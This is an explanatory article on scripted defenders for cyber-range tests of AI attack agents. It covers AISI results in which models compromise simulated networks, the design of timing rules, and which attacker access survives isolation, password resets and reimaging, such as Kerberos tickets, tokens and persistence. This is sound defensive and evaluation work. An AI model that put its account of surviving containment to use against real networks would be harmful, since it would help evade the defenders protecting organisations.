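# Timed containment and reset rules as scripted defenders in cyber range tests of AI attackers

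## What a scripted defender is, and why AI intrusion tests need one

A scripted defender is a program that guards a simulated computer network by following rules written before the test. At a set time, or a set delay after an alarm, it cuts a machine off from the network, changes passwords, or wipes a computer and restores it from a clean copy. No person or AI model makes defensive decisions during the test. Researchers have recently begun judging AI models by letting them attack a simulated network and seeing how far they get. The case for building a scripted defender is that in some of the most closely watched of these tests, nobody has responded to the attack.

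Security professionals call the simulated network a cyber range. Its real or emulated machines are connected much as a company's would be, and researchers can safely run attacks on them and measure the attacks. Ranges are older than AI attackers. Their biggest market is probably training human security staff, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the ranges the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was then starting to build. AISI is a government body that tests the most capable AI models before and after their release.

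The institute had begun with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a vulnerable server hides a string of text and the model scores by finding it. These are easy to grade but not much like an intrusion. A typical exercise has a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, usually running one operating system, with few false trails. A range can have separate network sections, several operating systems and a goal such as stealing data from the network. Ghanem also complained that capture-the-flag exercises rarely include decent defensive monitoring, which matters more here. He said that whether a model can avoid getting caught was "probably the first thing that I want to check". Nearly two years later, AISI's headline range results still do not show whether models can do this.

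### Running an AI attack agent on a range

An AI attack agent is a language model, or a program trained by trial and error, that chooses and carries out intrusion steps without human help. AISI tests language models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model works from a machine with standard security-testing tools and repeatedly reasons about what to try, issues a command and reads the result. A long run produces more text than fits in the model's context window, so the surrounding software condenses the earlier work and the agent continues from the summary.

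The run stops when the agent reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. AISI sets that budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and allowed up to 100 million per run on its earlier ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that a full-length run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers can therefore afford to repeat the attack, and ten runs per model is common.

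These attacks usually begin after the break-in. AISI's earlier ranges start the attacker with a foothold on the network, so they measure how it then finds its way around, gains privileges and moves from machine to machine. A defender's resets and cut-offs would also take effect during this stage.

The strictest way to score a run is by whether the agent reached the goal. The success rate is the share of runs in which it did. Testers can also give partial credit by counting the steps an agent completed along a known route, or they can count the machines it has taken over. Step counts require the designers to know the route in advance, and testers can learn little from them about why an agent stalled. AISI warns that an agent may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it fails to keep a long plan together. The number of machines an agent holds can fall during a run, but only if somebody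 defends the network.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's best-known range of early 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to reach a protected internal database and take sensitive data from it. The designers laid out a route of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

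No model had finished the range before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, with 2 complete runs out of 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Later in May, AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10. A difference of one run means very little at this sample size, because three successes in ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

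A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. No model had completed it by the end of April, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

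Both ranges contained deliberate weaknesses, and neither had active defenders or defensive tools. Agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so a reckless agent and a careful one got the same score if they reached the same step. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, similarly calls for tests that include active defenders.

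Zero Energy, which AISI announced on December 1, 2026, partly addressed this. It simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find its own route through a network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review.

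*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the design. The network has three separately administered Windows domains, for corporate systems, management and research. Staff log in once for all their services, administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, and traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted. Each machine also has endpoint protection, software that blocks or flags activity it identifies as malicious. The agent started on a machine with a network connection but no login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and it received no further guidance.

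AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

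AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result evidence of a rapid advance since April, which seems right. The April models followed a route left for them on a weakly defended network, while the newer models found their own through what AISI describes as original security research, including building and repairing their own tools.

But although the range was hardened, no human or AI responded to anything that happened on it. It ran automated endpoint protection but had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's alerts around the clock. An alert could fire in hour two and the network would be just as open to the agent in hour fifteen.

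The largest of AISI's other caveats concerns the agents' starting point, and it affects how the times can be used. A configuration mistake in the range's router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first taking over an outward-facing machine. They still lacked credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold AISI had not meant to give them. The median of 15.4 hours therefore doesn't measure how long GPT-6.2 Astra needs to get in from outside and reach the goal. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

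Several more conditions probably helped the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the models were not tested as the public gets them. Some Windows features that protect stored login secrets were also off, because they worked badly with the range's nested virtual machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The agents also had to gain control only once, and did not have to keep it, stay hidden or do any damage.

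It is harder to tell whether other conditions helped or hurt the agents. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or the leftover systems that accumulate in a real company, so an attacker had fewer openings but also less to search. The agents also had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve on them.

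### What a response would have changed

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores, but the timing of a defender's response would have mattered differently for each. A response at hour 1 or hour 5 would have come while every GPT-6.2 Astra run was still going. By hour 20, at least half of those runs were over, while most GPT-6 Astra runs were still going.

Finish times can't show how much a response at hour 5 would matter. An agent still working at that point may hold nothing of value, or it may be one step from the end. The response may remove the access the agent depends on, or miss it. An agent that loses ground can also often use what it has learned to regain it faster than it did the first time. RAND saw a version of this when one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on a target. RAND warned that a system may be quicker and cheaper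 to attack than benchmarks suggest if it is only partly patched or an earlier incident was never fully resolved. A sloppy response at hour 5 could therefore be worth little more than no response.

A scripted defender also helps compare models that solve every run. Their success rates are identical, so only time and cost distinguish them. A defender that acts on a timer can stop the slower model before it finishes, so some of the difference in speed shows up in the success rate again. It also gives the test some headroom, which Zero Energy lost the first time AISI used it.

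The simplest way to find out is to run the same attack with the defender switched on and with it switched off. The Zero Energy results can serve as the undefended baseline if the defended runs use the same models, starting point and budget. If AISI corrected the router and added a defender in the same revision, a lower score could come from either change.

A scripted defender supplies the response. Its rules come in two families:

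- A scheduled rule acts at set times, whether or not anything suspicious has happened. An example would be "replace every administrator password at hour 6", or "restore each server from a clean copy every night".
- An alert-triggered rule acts a set delay after a specified alert, or after a specified number of them. An example would be "30 minutes after the first serious alert on a machine, cut that machine off from the network".

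A scheduled rule needs no detection, so it works equally well against a quiet attacker and a noisy one, but it may fire long before the attacker has gained anything or just after the attacker has finished. An alert-triggered rule follows the attack more closely, but it works only as well as the alerts do. If no alert fires, the defender does nothing for the whole run and the score is the same as with no defender. A script can use both kinds of rule. A language model that watches the network and picks its own responses is not a scripted defender, even if it has a written playbook, because it makes decisions during the test.

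The advantages of a scripted defender over a human one are mostly practical. A median GPT-6 Astra run would take up more than five eight-hour shifts, and a tester needs about ten runs for each model. Human defenders would also get tired, learn the range and improve between runs, so a model tested in December would face a different opponent from one tested in April. A script takes almost no work to rerun and applies the same rules to every model. But it lacks judgement. A human analyst who finds a stolen password will ask where else it has been used, and may wait to disconnect a machine until the extent of the break-in is clear. A script does neither unless its designers planned for it, and it cannot adapt when the attacker changes course. It also doesn't account for the harm its actions would do to a real company, so a rule that wiped every machine every hour would look excellent on a range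 with no real users.

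## How a timing rule is written, and which clock it runs on

A human analyst who cuts a machine off from the network can decide on the spot how long to leave it off and what to do if the command fails. For a scripted defender, these decisions have to be made before the test. Two testers could write quite different programs from the rule "30 minutes after the first serious alert on a machine, cut that machine off", because it omits details such as when to reconnect the machine. One program might reconnect it after an hour, while the other might never do so.

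A full rule has seven settings. The example values here are invented:

| Setting | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the event or time that starts the rule | a high-severity alert |
| Delay | how long the program waits before acting | 30 minutes |
| Target | the machine, account or network section it acts on | the machine named in the alert |
| Action | what it does | isolation |
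| Duration | how long the effect lasts | 4 hours |
| Repetition | whether the rule can fire again | up to 3 times per machine |
| Failure | what happens if the action doesn't work | retry every 5 minutes, 3 times |

Written out in order, they give a complete rule:

```
RULE:  isolate a machine after a serious alert
CLOCK: wall-clock time

when a high-severity alert names machine M:
    if this rule is already running for M: ignore the alert
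    if this rule has already run 3 times for M: log the alert and stop

    wait 30 minutes
    isolate M
    if M is still connected:
        try again every 5 minutes, at most 3 more times
    if M is still connected after that:
        log the failure and stop

    keep M isolated for 4 hours
    reconnect M
```

For a scheduled rule, the trigger becomes a time ("at hour 6") and the delay disappears.

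The response delay runs from the alert until the action takes effect, so it is longer than the 30 minutes set in this rule. If the isolation command takes two minutes to work, the delay is 32 minutes. If it works only on the last retry, the delay is more than 45 minutes. Testers should therefore log when the machine went offline as well as the wait time set in the rule.

The duration of a containment action can matter as much as the delay before it. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) used a simple defender that could isolate a machine, which was automatically reconnected after five time steps. Runs lasted at most 25 steps, so a single isolation could cover a fifth of the attack. The same rule would have been a much weaker defence if each isolation had lasted only one step.

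### CyberBattleSim: scan and reimage

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 as a highly simplified network for training attackers by trial and error. It came with a basic defender that detects the attacker with a preset probability and reimages the infected machines. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, add that this defender picks machines at random, acts within the attacker's step and must keep a minimum share of the network available.

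That minimum is a crude but sensible guard against a script that wins by wiping everything. Kunz and colleagues set it at 60% for the defenders they trained themselves, and a defender that broke the limit lost the game immediately.

C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders*, part of the documentation for an extended version of the simulator, sets the rule out in more detail:

1. Every `scan_frequency` attacker actions, the defender picks up to `scan_capacity` machines at random.
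2. If the attacker is on one of them, the defender detects it with probability `detection_probability`.
3. The defender reimages the machine, unless the attacker has gained a status there that blocks this response.
4. The machine stays offline for `reimaging_duration` time steps.
5. When the machine returns, an attacker that had established persistence regains control of it automatically.

C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation* requires a target to be running, so the attacker can't attack the machine while it is offline. If the attacker has persistence, the defender gains only this downtime.

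The defender's strength depends on the first three settings together. Suppose a network has 20 machines, and the defender scans 3 of them every 10 attacker actions, with a 50% chance of detecting an attacker on a scanned machine. An attacker holding one machine has a 7.5% chance of losing it at each scan (3/20 × 0.5) and a 46% chance of keeping it through 100 actions. Scanning 6 machines every 20 actions would give almost the same result. Readers can therefore tell very little about the defender's strength from a test report that gives only the scan frequency.

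The documentation gives no default values for these settings and no reasons for choosing particular ones. The values are in two configuration files, one for training and one for testing, which users can edit. Microsoft's account of the original defender describes reimaging only as "an operation spanning multiple simulation steps".

Because of the random draws, two runs with identical settings can also go very differently. A tester comparing two models against this defender needs more runs than with a fixed timetable, and should at least save the random seeds so that others can repeat the test.

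### Perry: restore whatever touches a decoy

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for testing deception against attackers on emulated networks, where the machines run real operating systems. Its "stateful" defender reacts to events during the run. The defender first places decoy machines in randomly chosen parts of the network and decoy login credentials on randomly chosen machines. It then subscribes to an alert that fires when a machine connects to a decoy. When the alert arrives, the defender restores both the decoy and the machine that contacted it from clean snapshots.

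This is an alert-triggered rule with the delay set to zero. The published pseudocode also has no limit on repetition and no branch for a failed restore. Staff have little reason to touch a decoy, so wiping a machine at the first alert is more reasonable here than with most kinds of alert, where frequent false alarms from ordinary staff would make it reckless. But an attacker who never touches a decoy triggers no response at all.

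Even with a delay of zero, there is still a response delay, because the monitoring software has to record the connection, the defender has to find it in a database it queries continually, and the snapshot has to load. Singer and colleagues measured 1 to 7.3 minutes to launch an entire network from snapshots, so restoring one machine probably takes a few minutes at most. They don't choose a response delay or discuss what a realistic one would be. It is however long their software takes, which could change on faster hardware.

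The main timing value they do set is a 75-minute limit on each run, for which they give no reason. The limit affects the results because they record a failed attack as having taken the maximum time. A longer limit would therefore raise the average time for any defence that stops some attacks completely.

Perry's main contribution to rule-writing is that testers can try the same rule on several ranges without rewriting it. The defender's author writes "restore this host", and the framework translates that into commands for whatever network is in use. The stateful defender took 467 lines of code with ordinary tools and 44 with Perry.

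### CybORG: actions that take time and cost points

CybORG is a simulator from Australian defence scientists. It is used in the CAGE Challenges, public competitions organised by TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Most entrants submit defenders trained by trial and error, but a fixed script can use the same actions. The second challenge supplied one, Heuristic Restore, as a baseline. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that this script uses only the Restore action and relies only on the latest observation, and compares this to responding immediately to a known alert.

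In that second challenge the defender gets one action per time step, and has two ways to clean a machine. Remove works only if the attacker has not yet gained full administrative control. Restore works even then, but costs a point. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defender's score for each step as:

$$R = -0.1(H-1) - S - A - 10I$$

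$H$ is the number of user machines the attacker fully controls, and $S$ is the number of servers. The formula subtracts one from $H$ because the attacker starts with a machine the defender can never recover. $A$ is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the main operational server.

The formula implies a timing policy. The defender loses one point for each step an attacker is on a server, so a Restore there makes up for its one-point penalty after a single step. On a user machine the loss is only a tenth of a point per step, so a Restore takes ten steps to make up for the penalty, unless it also stops the attacker from moving on to something more valuable. The shortest games last 30 steps. Doubling the penalty would make it sensible to leave many more user machines infected. Kiely and colleagues call Restore "costly", which explains why there is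 a penalty but not why it is one point.

The second challenge also shows why the failure setting matters. According to *CybORG plus plus*, which documents a debugged version of the simulator, Remove always reported success, even when it had failed, so a script told to retry after a failure would never have retried. If the attacker tried to gain full control of a machine in the same step as the defender restored it, the simulator resolved the tie in the defender's favor.

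In the fourth challenge, actions take time. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* gives these durations in ticks, the simulator's unit of time:

| Defender action | Ticks | Attacker action | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | 1 | Break into a machine | 4 |
| Analyse a machine | 2 | Gain full control of it | 2 |
| Remove | 3 | Disrupt a service | 2 |
| Restore | 5 | | |

Neither side can cancel an action once it has begun. An episode lasts 500 ticks. A network zone can contain up to 16 machines, so one defender would need 80 ticks to restore a full zone, at five ticks per machine.

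The challenge sets how long each action takes, and TTCP gives no reason for the individual values. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), which presents a defender built for the challenge, gives only a general reason, that actions take more than one step "for increased realism". This justifies giving actions durations but doesn't explain how much longer it should take to restore a machine than to break into one.

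Action durations can determine whether the attacker or the defender wins. *NetForge RL* (2026), which describes another simulator with timed actions, specifies that an action that starts at tick $t$ and has duration $d$ takes effect at tick $t + d$. If this rule is applied to the durations in the table, a defender who starts a Restore the moment an attacker breaks into a machine is one tick too late. The attacker needs two ticks to gain full control and two more to disrupt a service, and the Restore takes effect one tick after that. A three-tick Restore would take effect before the disruption.

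In *NetForge RL*, isolating a machine can also abort an attacker's action still under way against it. A range could instead let the action finish, so a rule's author also has to specify which happens.

A rule can also fire while the defender is busy. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the fourth challenge's simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender whose previous action is still running. If the discarded order was a Restore, the simulator still deducts one point, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables.

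Checking whether a defender is busy before giving an order has a large effect on scores. One of the two leading defenders in the challenge normally makes this check and scores about −191 per episode. When Rice and colleagues switched the check off, it lost another 100 points, almost all of them penalties for Restores that never ran. They also tested a scripted supervisor that sent orders to each of the two defenders. Holding those orders until the defender was free improved the scores by 25 and 28 points per episode, and by 173 and 316 against a more destructive attacker.

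The failure setting has to cover an action that never starts as well as one that doesn't work. The program can drop the order, hold it, or interrupt its current action. Holding seems the safest default, but it lengthens the response delay, and a defender with many orders waiting may act long after the time its rule specifies.

### Wall-clock time, attacker actions or tokens

These platforms use different clocks. C-CyberBattleSim counts attacker actions, while Perry runs in real time. CAGE's ticks are close to an action count, except that slow actions take more than one tick. A tick has no fixed length in real time. If it stands for one minute, a Restore in the fourth challenge takes five minutes and an episode lasts over eight hours. If it stands for ten seconds, the Restore takes 50 seconds and the episode less than an hour and a half.

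When a language model attacks an emulated network, the tester can choose among three clocks for a timing rule. A wall-clock rule fires after a set number of minutes, an action rule after the attacker has issued a set number of commands, and a token rule after the model has read and written a set amount of text.

Wall-clock time is the easiest to relate to a real company, whose staff and backup systems also work in minutes. But it makes the defender's strength depend on the attacker's speed. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tests a system of AI defence agents, the attacker pauses for 1 to 60 seconds between steps, depending on the scenario. A shorter pause makes the scenario harder by giving the defender less time to respond. The stated purpose of the one-second pause is to create a close race between the attacker's next login and the defender's attempt to revoke its access. When the attacker is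 a language model, the model's own speed sets much of the pace.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a credential reset at hour 10 would come about two-thirds of the way through. If the same model made the same decisions on hardware that generated text twice as fast, the run would shrink towards 7.7 hours and the attack would finish before the reset. The model's success rate against this defender could therefore rise sharply without any improvement in its hacking ability.

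It would not shrink all the way to 7.7 hours, because some of the time goes on waiting for scans, logins and other tools, and a faster model doesn't speed those up. If $W$ is the waiting time, $M$ the time the model spends generating text and $s$ the speed-up, the new run time is

$$T = W + \frac{M}{s}$$

For a model that runs twice as fast, the result depends on how much of the original 15.4 hours was waiting:

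| Share of the run spent waiting | New run time | Reset at hour 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 hours | too late |
| 25% | 9.6 hours | too late |
| 50% | 11.6 hours | in time |
| 75% | 13.5 hours | in time |

A tester who logs waiting time separately can make this calculation for a new model or faster hardware before rerunning anything. Without that log, wall-clock results from different years are hard to compare. Even within a year, a commercial model's speed can vary with how busy the provider's computers are.

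Five agents exploring different parts of a network can do more per minute than one, even if each runs at the same speed and waits just as long for its tools. *NetForge RL* limits each agent's pace by allowing it only one action at a time, but more agents can still do more in total. Under a wall-clock rule, a team of attackers therefore gets more done before the defender acts, as it would in a real company.

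An action clock removes most of these effects. If the defender scans every 50 commands, the scans come twice as often when the model runs twice as fast. An action clock also makes results easier to reproduce, and it suits simulators, where thinking takes no simulated time. Wolk and colleagues found that Heuristic Restore took about 6 microseconds to choose an action and their slowest trained defender about 28 milliseconds, but both got one action per turn.

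An action clock hides the real advantage an attacker gains from speed. Actions also vary greatly in size. One command might list the files in a folder, while another starts a script that checks every machine on the network. A model that packs more work into each command would face fewer scans for the same attack. With several agents, the tester also has to decide whether to count their commands together or separately. Five agents with separate counters could issue almost five times as many commands before the first scan.

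Efficient attackers also have an advantage under an action clock, though this seems fairer. On the toy network that Microsoft used to introduce CyberBattleSim, the best strategy takes about 20 actions, while people need about 50 on their first attempt. A defender that scans every 25 actions would never scan before the best strategy finished, but would scan at least once during a typical person's first attempt.

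Token clocks would be convenient for AI tests, since AISI already sets its run budgets in tokens. On a 100-million-token run, a reset could fire at 25 million. The timing would not change with the provider's speed, and it would track cost fairly well. But real companies don't schedule their defenses by token count, and a model that writes more to do the same work would face more resets. The clock would also stop while the model waited for a long scan, when a real defender would have a good chance to catch up.

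Wall-clock time is the best choice for judging whether a response would have stopped an attack in practice, despite its drawbacks. The tester can reduce these drawbacks by recording the attacker's action and token counts each time the defender acts. If the hour-10 reset came after, say, 2,000 commands and 40 million tokens, a later tester could rerun the test with the reset at the same point in a faster model's attack.

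## What isolation, credential resets and reimaging take from an attacker

A defensive action can fire well before an attack ends and still fail to stop it, because it removes only part of what the attacker holds. The three main actions remove different parts:

| Action | Attacker loses | Attacker keeps | When the loss takes effect | Staff lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | live control of the machine and any route through it | other machines, stolen credentials, programs already running | as soon as the cut-off works | the machine, until someone reconnects it |
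| Credential reset | new logins with the old password or key | open sessions, existing tickets and tokens, programs on machines | at once for new logins, often hours later for the rest | their own logins and some sessions |
| Reimaging | everything stored or running on the machine | other machines, stolen credentials, knowledge of the way in | when the wipe begins | the machine during the restore, and recent data |

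Much of the official detail on these actions comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced a database of countermeasures for use after a break-in that lists the intended effect and risks of each.

### Isolation

Once a machine is isolated, an attacker can no longer send it commands or use it to reach other machines. But automated actions that need no live contact may continue, according to CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025). For example, a program started at hour 4 could keep searching the machine's files after isolation at hour 5. Isolation also leaves the machine's contents unchanged, so if a rule reconnects it four hours later without cleaning it, the attacker regains whatever they had there. An attacker who had enough to do elsewhere in the meantime may have lost no time.

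Full isolation blocks all of a machine's connections, while partial isolation leaves some open, usually to keep a service running. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for US federal agencies, requires responders to weigh the two. If an attacker has taken over a file server that staff need, blocking only its internet link keeps the files available on the internal network. This shuts out an attacker who controls the server from outside, but not one who controls it from another machine on the same network. AISI's earlier ranges start the agent inside the network, so a partial isolation rule that makes sense for a real company could have no effect there.

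The tester also has to decide whether the defender may isolate the machine the attacker starts on. If the defender may do this and never reconnects the machine, the first correct alert can end the run. The success rate would then mostly measure whether the alert fired in time. The second CAGE challenge avoided this by giving the attacker one machine that the defender could never recover.

Isolating one machine leaves the attacker with its other footholds and the passwords it has copied. If the machine held an administrator's password, the attacker can use that password from anywhere else it has access. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* deals with a spying campaign that reached US government networks through SolarWinds' network-management software. It directs responders to treat any credential found on a compromised machine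 as at risk, and any system later accessed from those accounts as compromised. A script that isolates only the machine named in an alert does not check for these other exposed accounts and systems.

CISA advises responders to find out what a machine does and who uses it before isolating it. Isolating one laptop for a few hours is a nuisance that a spare can fix, but isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network, could lock out everyone who depends on it.

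### Credential resets and the access that outlasts them

Resetting a password stops new logins with the old one as soon as the change reaches the servers that check passwords. But most systems check the password once, at login, and then issue a digital pass that lets the user keep opening files. That pass can remain valid after the password changes.

On Windows networks the passes are called tickets, and Kerberos issues them. A user who logs in receives a ticket-granting ticket, then exchanges it for service tickets, each for a particular service. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* recommends a limit of 10 hours for ticket-granting tickets, and its *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* recommends the same limit for service tickets. After an administrator disables an account, its user may still be able to use services with existing tickets. A connection that is already open continues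 after its ticket expires.

Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket renewal* recommends letting users renew a ticket-granting ticket for up to 7 days, so some ticket-based access may last longer than 10 hours.

Websites and cloud services use tokens in much the same way. CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025) distinguishes tokens that the server keeps a record of and can cancel at once from the more common "stateless" tokens, which it can't cancel before they expire. The server can still revoke the refresh token, a separate credential used to obtain new access tokens, so the attacker loses access when the current access token expires.

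Suppose a defender resets a password at hour 5 and does nothing else. With Microsoft's recommended ticket lifetimes, the attacker's access would end at these times:

| What the attacker obtained before hour 5 | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| The password | hour 5 |
| A Kerberos ticket issued just before the reset | about hour 15, or later if the attacker can renew it |
| A connection that is already open | when either side closes it |
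| A stateless token with a 5-minute lifetime | within 5 minutes |
| A refresh token | when it expires or the service revokes it |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes. A ticket issued at hour 4 would normally still have been valid when that run ended, so a password reset at hour 5 might have had no effect.

Two testers who both report "a credential reset at hour 5" could therefore have run very different defences. The stronger version also closes open sessions and revokes tokens. A rule should list each of these actions because they are separate commands. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, for example, has its own entry in the database and forces the affected users to sign in again.

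A reset also achieves little if the attacker can steal the new credential. CISA calls a password reset a temporary solution to token theft, because an attacker who can still steal tokens may be able to take over the account again. If staff type their new passwords on a machine the attacker controls, the reset may delay the attacker only until the staff next log in.

### The two-step krbtgt reset

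Each Windows domain has an account called krbtgt whose key protects the domain's tickets. An attacker with that key can make valid tickets for itself, even after defenders reset ordinary users' passwords.

The remedy is to reset the krbtgt password twice. The account keeps its two most recent passwords, so a domain controller might go on using the old one after a single reset. The second reset removes it from the history. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a 10-hour wait between resets because that is the default maximum lifetime of a ticket, so a network that allows longer-lived tickets needs a longer wait. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) gives the same minimum, but mainly to give the first reset time to spread through a large network.

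The wait between resets seems to help legitimate users more than it helps security. By the second reset, most tickets issued under the old password have expired, so fewer people lose access. Microsoft staff wrote in an FAQ on the procedure that a gap of 10 hours or more may greatly reduce disruption and "makes the auditors happy", but may bring no security benefit. During the wait, an attacker with the old key may still be able to use it. Some disruption remains either way. CISA warns that the reset invalidates tickets that applications rely on, and that non-Windows machines may be unable to get new ones until the old ones expire.

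The 10-hour gap follows from the protocol and its settings, so a tester can justify it without data on real incidents, which is rare for a timing value. A script that makes the first reset at hour 5 should make the second no earlier than hour 15, unless the range uses shorter-lived tickets. At hour 15, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have had 24 minutes left.

But the protocol fixes only the gap between the resets, and gives no reason to start at hour 5 instead of hour 1. Routine practice doesn't help much in choosing a start time either. EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025*, a copy of a US defence security baseline, requires a krbtgt reset at least every 180 days. If a company reset it exactly every 180 days, the chance of a reset starting during a 15.4-hour attack would be about 1 in 280.

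On a range scored like Zero Energy, the krbtgt reset might not matter, because an attacker generally needs something close to full control of a domain to get its krbtgt key, and control of the research domain was the agent's goal. The reset would matter more if the agent had to keep control for some time or had to use one domain to reach another.

### Reimaging and the time to retake a machine

Reimaging takes far more from an attacker on a single machine. According to CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025), it ends the attacker's persistence, remote control and running programs. The attacker loses the machine as soon as the wipe begins, although in C-CyberBattleSim an attacker with persistence gets it back automatically afterwards. On real machines this should be rare, but it can happen if the attacker has tampered with the firmware or the clean image. Staff can't use the machine during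 the restore and lose any data saved since the last clean backup.

A clean copy may still contain the flaw that let the attacker in. CISA's instructions end with installing any necessary patches. The US standards agency NIST likewise advises fixing the root causes of an incident before returning a restored machine to normal use, in its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of Special Publication 800-61. A script that only loads a snapshot does not fix that flaw, and it can even undo an earlier credential reset, because a password stored on the machine returns to its old value.

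The attacker can then take the machine again. If it needs this machine to continue, the delay it suffers is

$$D = d + r$$

where $d$ is the time the machine is offline and $r$ is the time the attacker needs to retake it. With a 5-minute restore and a 10-minute retake, the attacker loses 15 minutes, or 1.6% of a 15.4-hour run. If retaking the machine takes three hours, the same restore costs the attacker more than three hours. The defender's rule is identical in both cases.

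A tester should therefore measure $r$ before choosing how often to reimage. One way is to let the agent take a machine in an otherwise undefended run, restore the machine once, and record how long the agent needs to get back in. The tester has to repeat this for different machines and models, since one average would hide large differences. If the agent never returns, the tester should record that separately, because the agent may no longer have needed the machine.

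With language models, $r$ also depends on the summaries an agent continues from during a long run. If the latest summary includes the password or method that worked before, the agent may be back within minutes; otherwise it may have to find the way in again. Changing how the summaries work between two tests could therefore make reimaging look stronger or weaker even if the defender stayed the same.

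### How often AI agents keep access after a disruption

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persistence. Its 203 tasks begin after the break-in, giving the agent limited access to a compromised system and requiring it to set up a lasting way back in. The evaluator then withdraws the agent's initial credentials and, depending on the task, stops programs, restarts services, reboots the machine or recreates its container. To pass, the agent's access must survive and the system's legitimate services must still work. Each model gets three attempts at a task, of up to 40 turns each, and one success is enough.

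Five models using the same supporting software passed between 27.6% and 42.4% of the 203 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the most, 86, but later failed to solve Zero Energy.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came before any disruption. It established a working means of access in 48.3% of tasks, and still had it in 46.3% after losing its initial credentials and in 44.8% after the final restart or rebuild. Working access therefore survived the whole sequence about 93% of the time. The final pass rate is slightly below 44.8% because the agent sometimes damaged legitimate services.

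Chen and colleagues also ran 128 of the tasks with the systems' built-in defences off and then on. These defences include signature checks on software and policies that reject unauthorised programs:

| Model | Passed, defences off | Passed, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 of 128 | 17 of 128 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52 of 128 | 14 of 128 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 of 128 | 13 of 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 of 128 | 11 of 128 |
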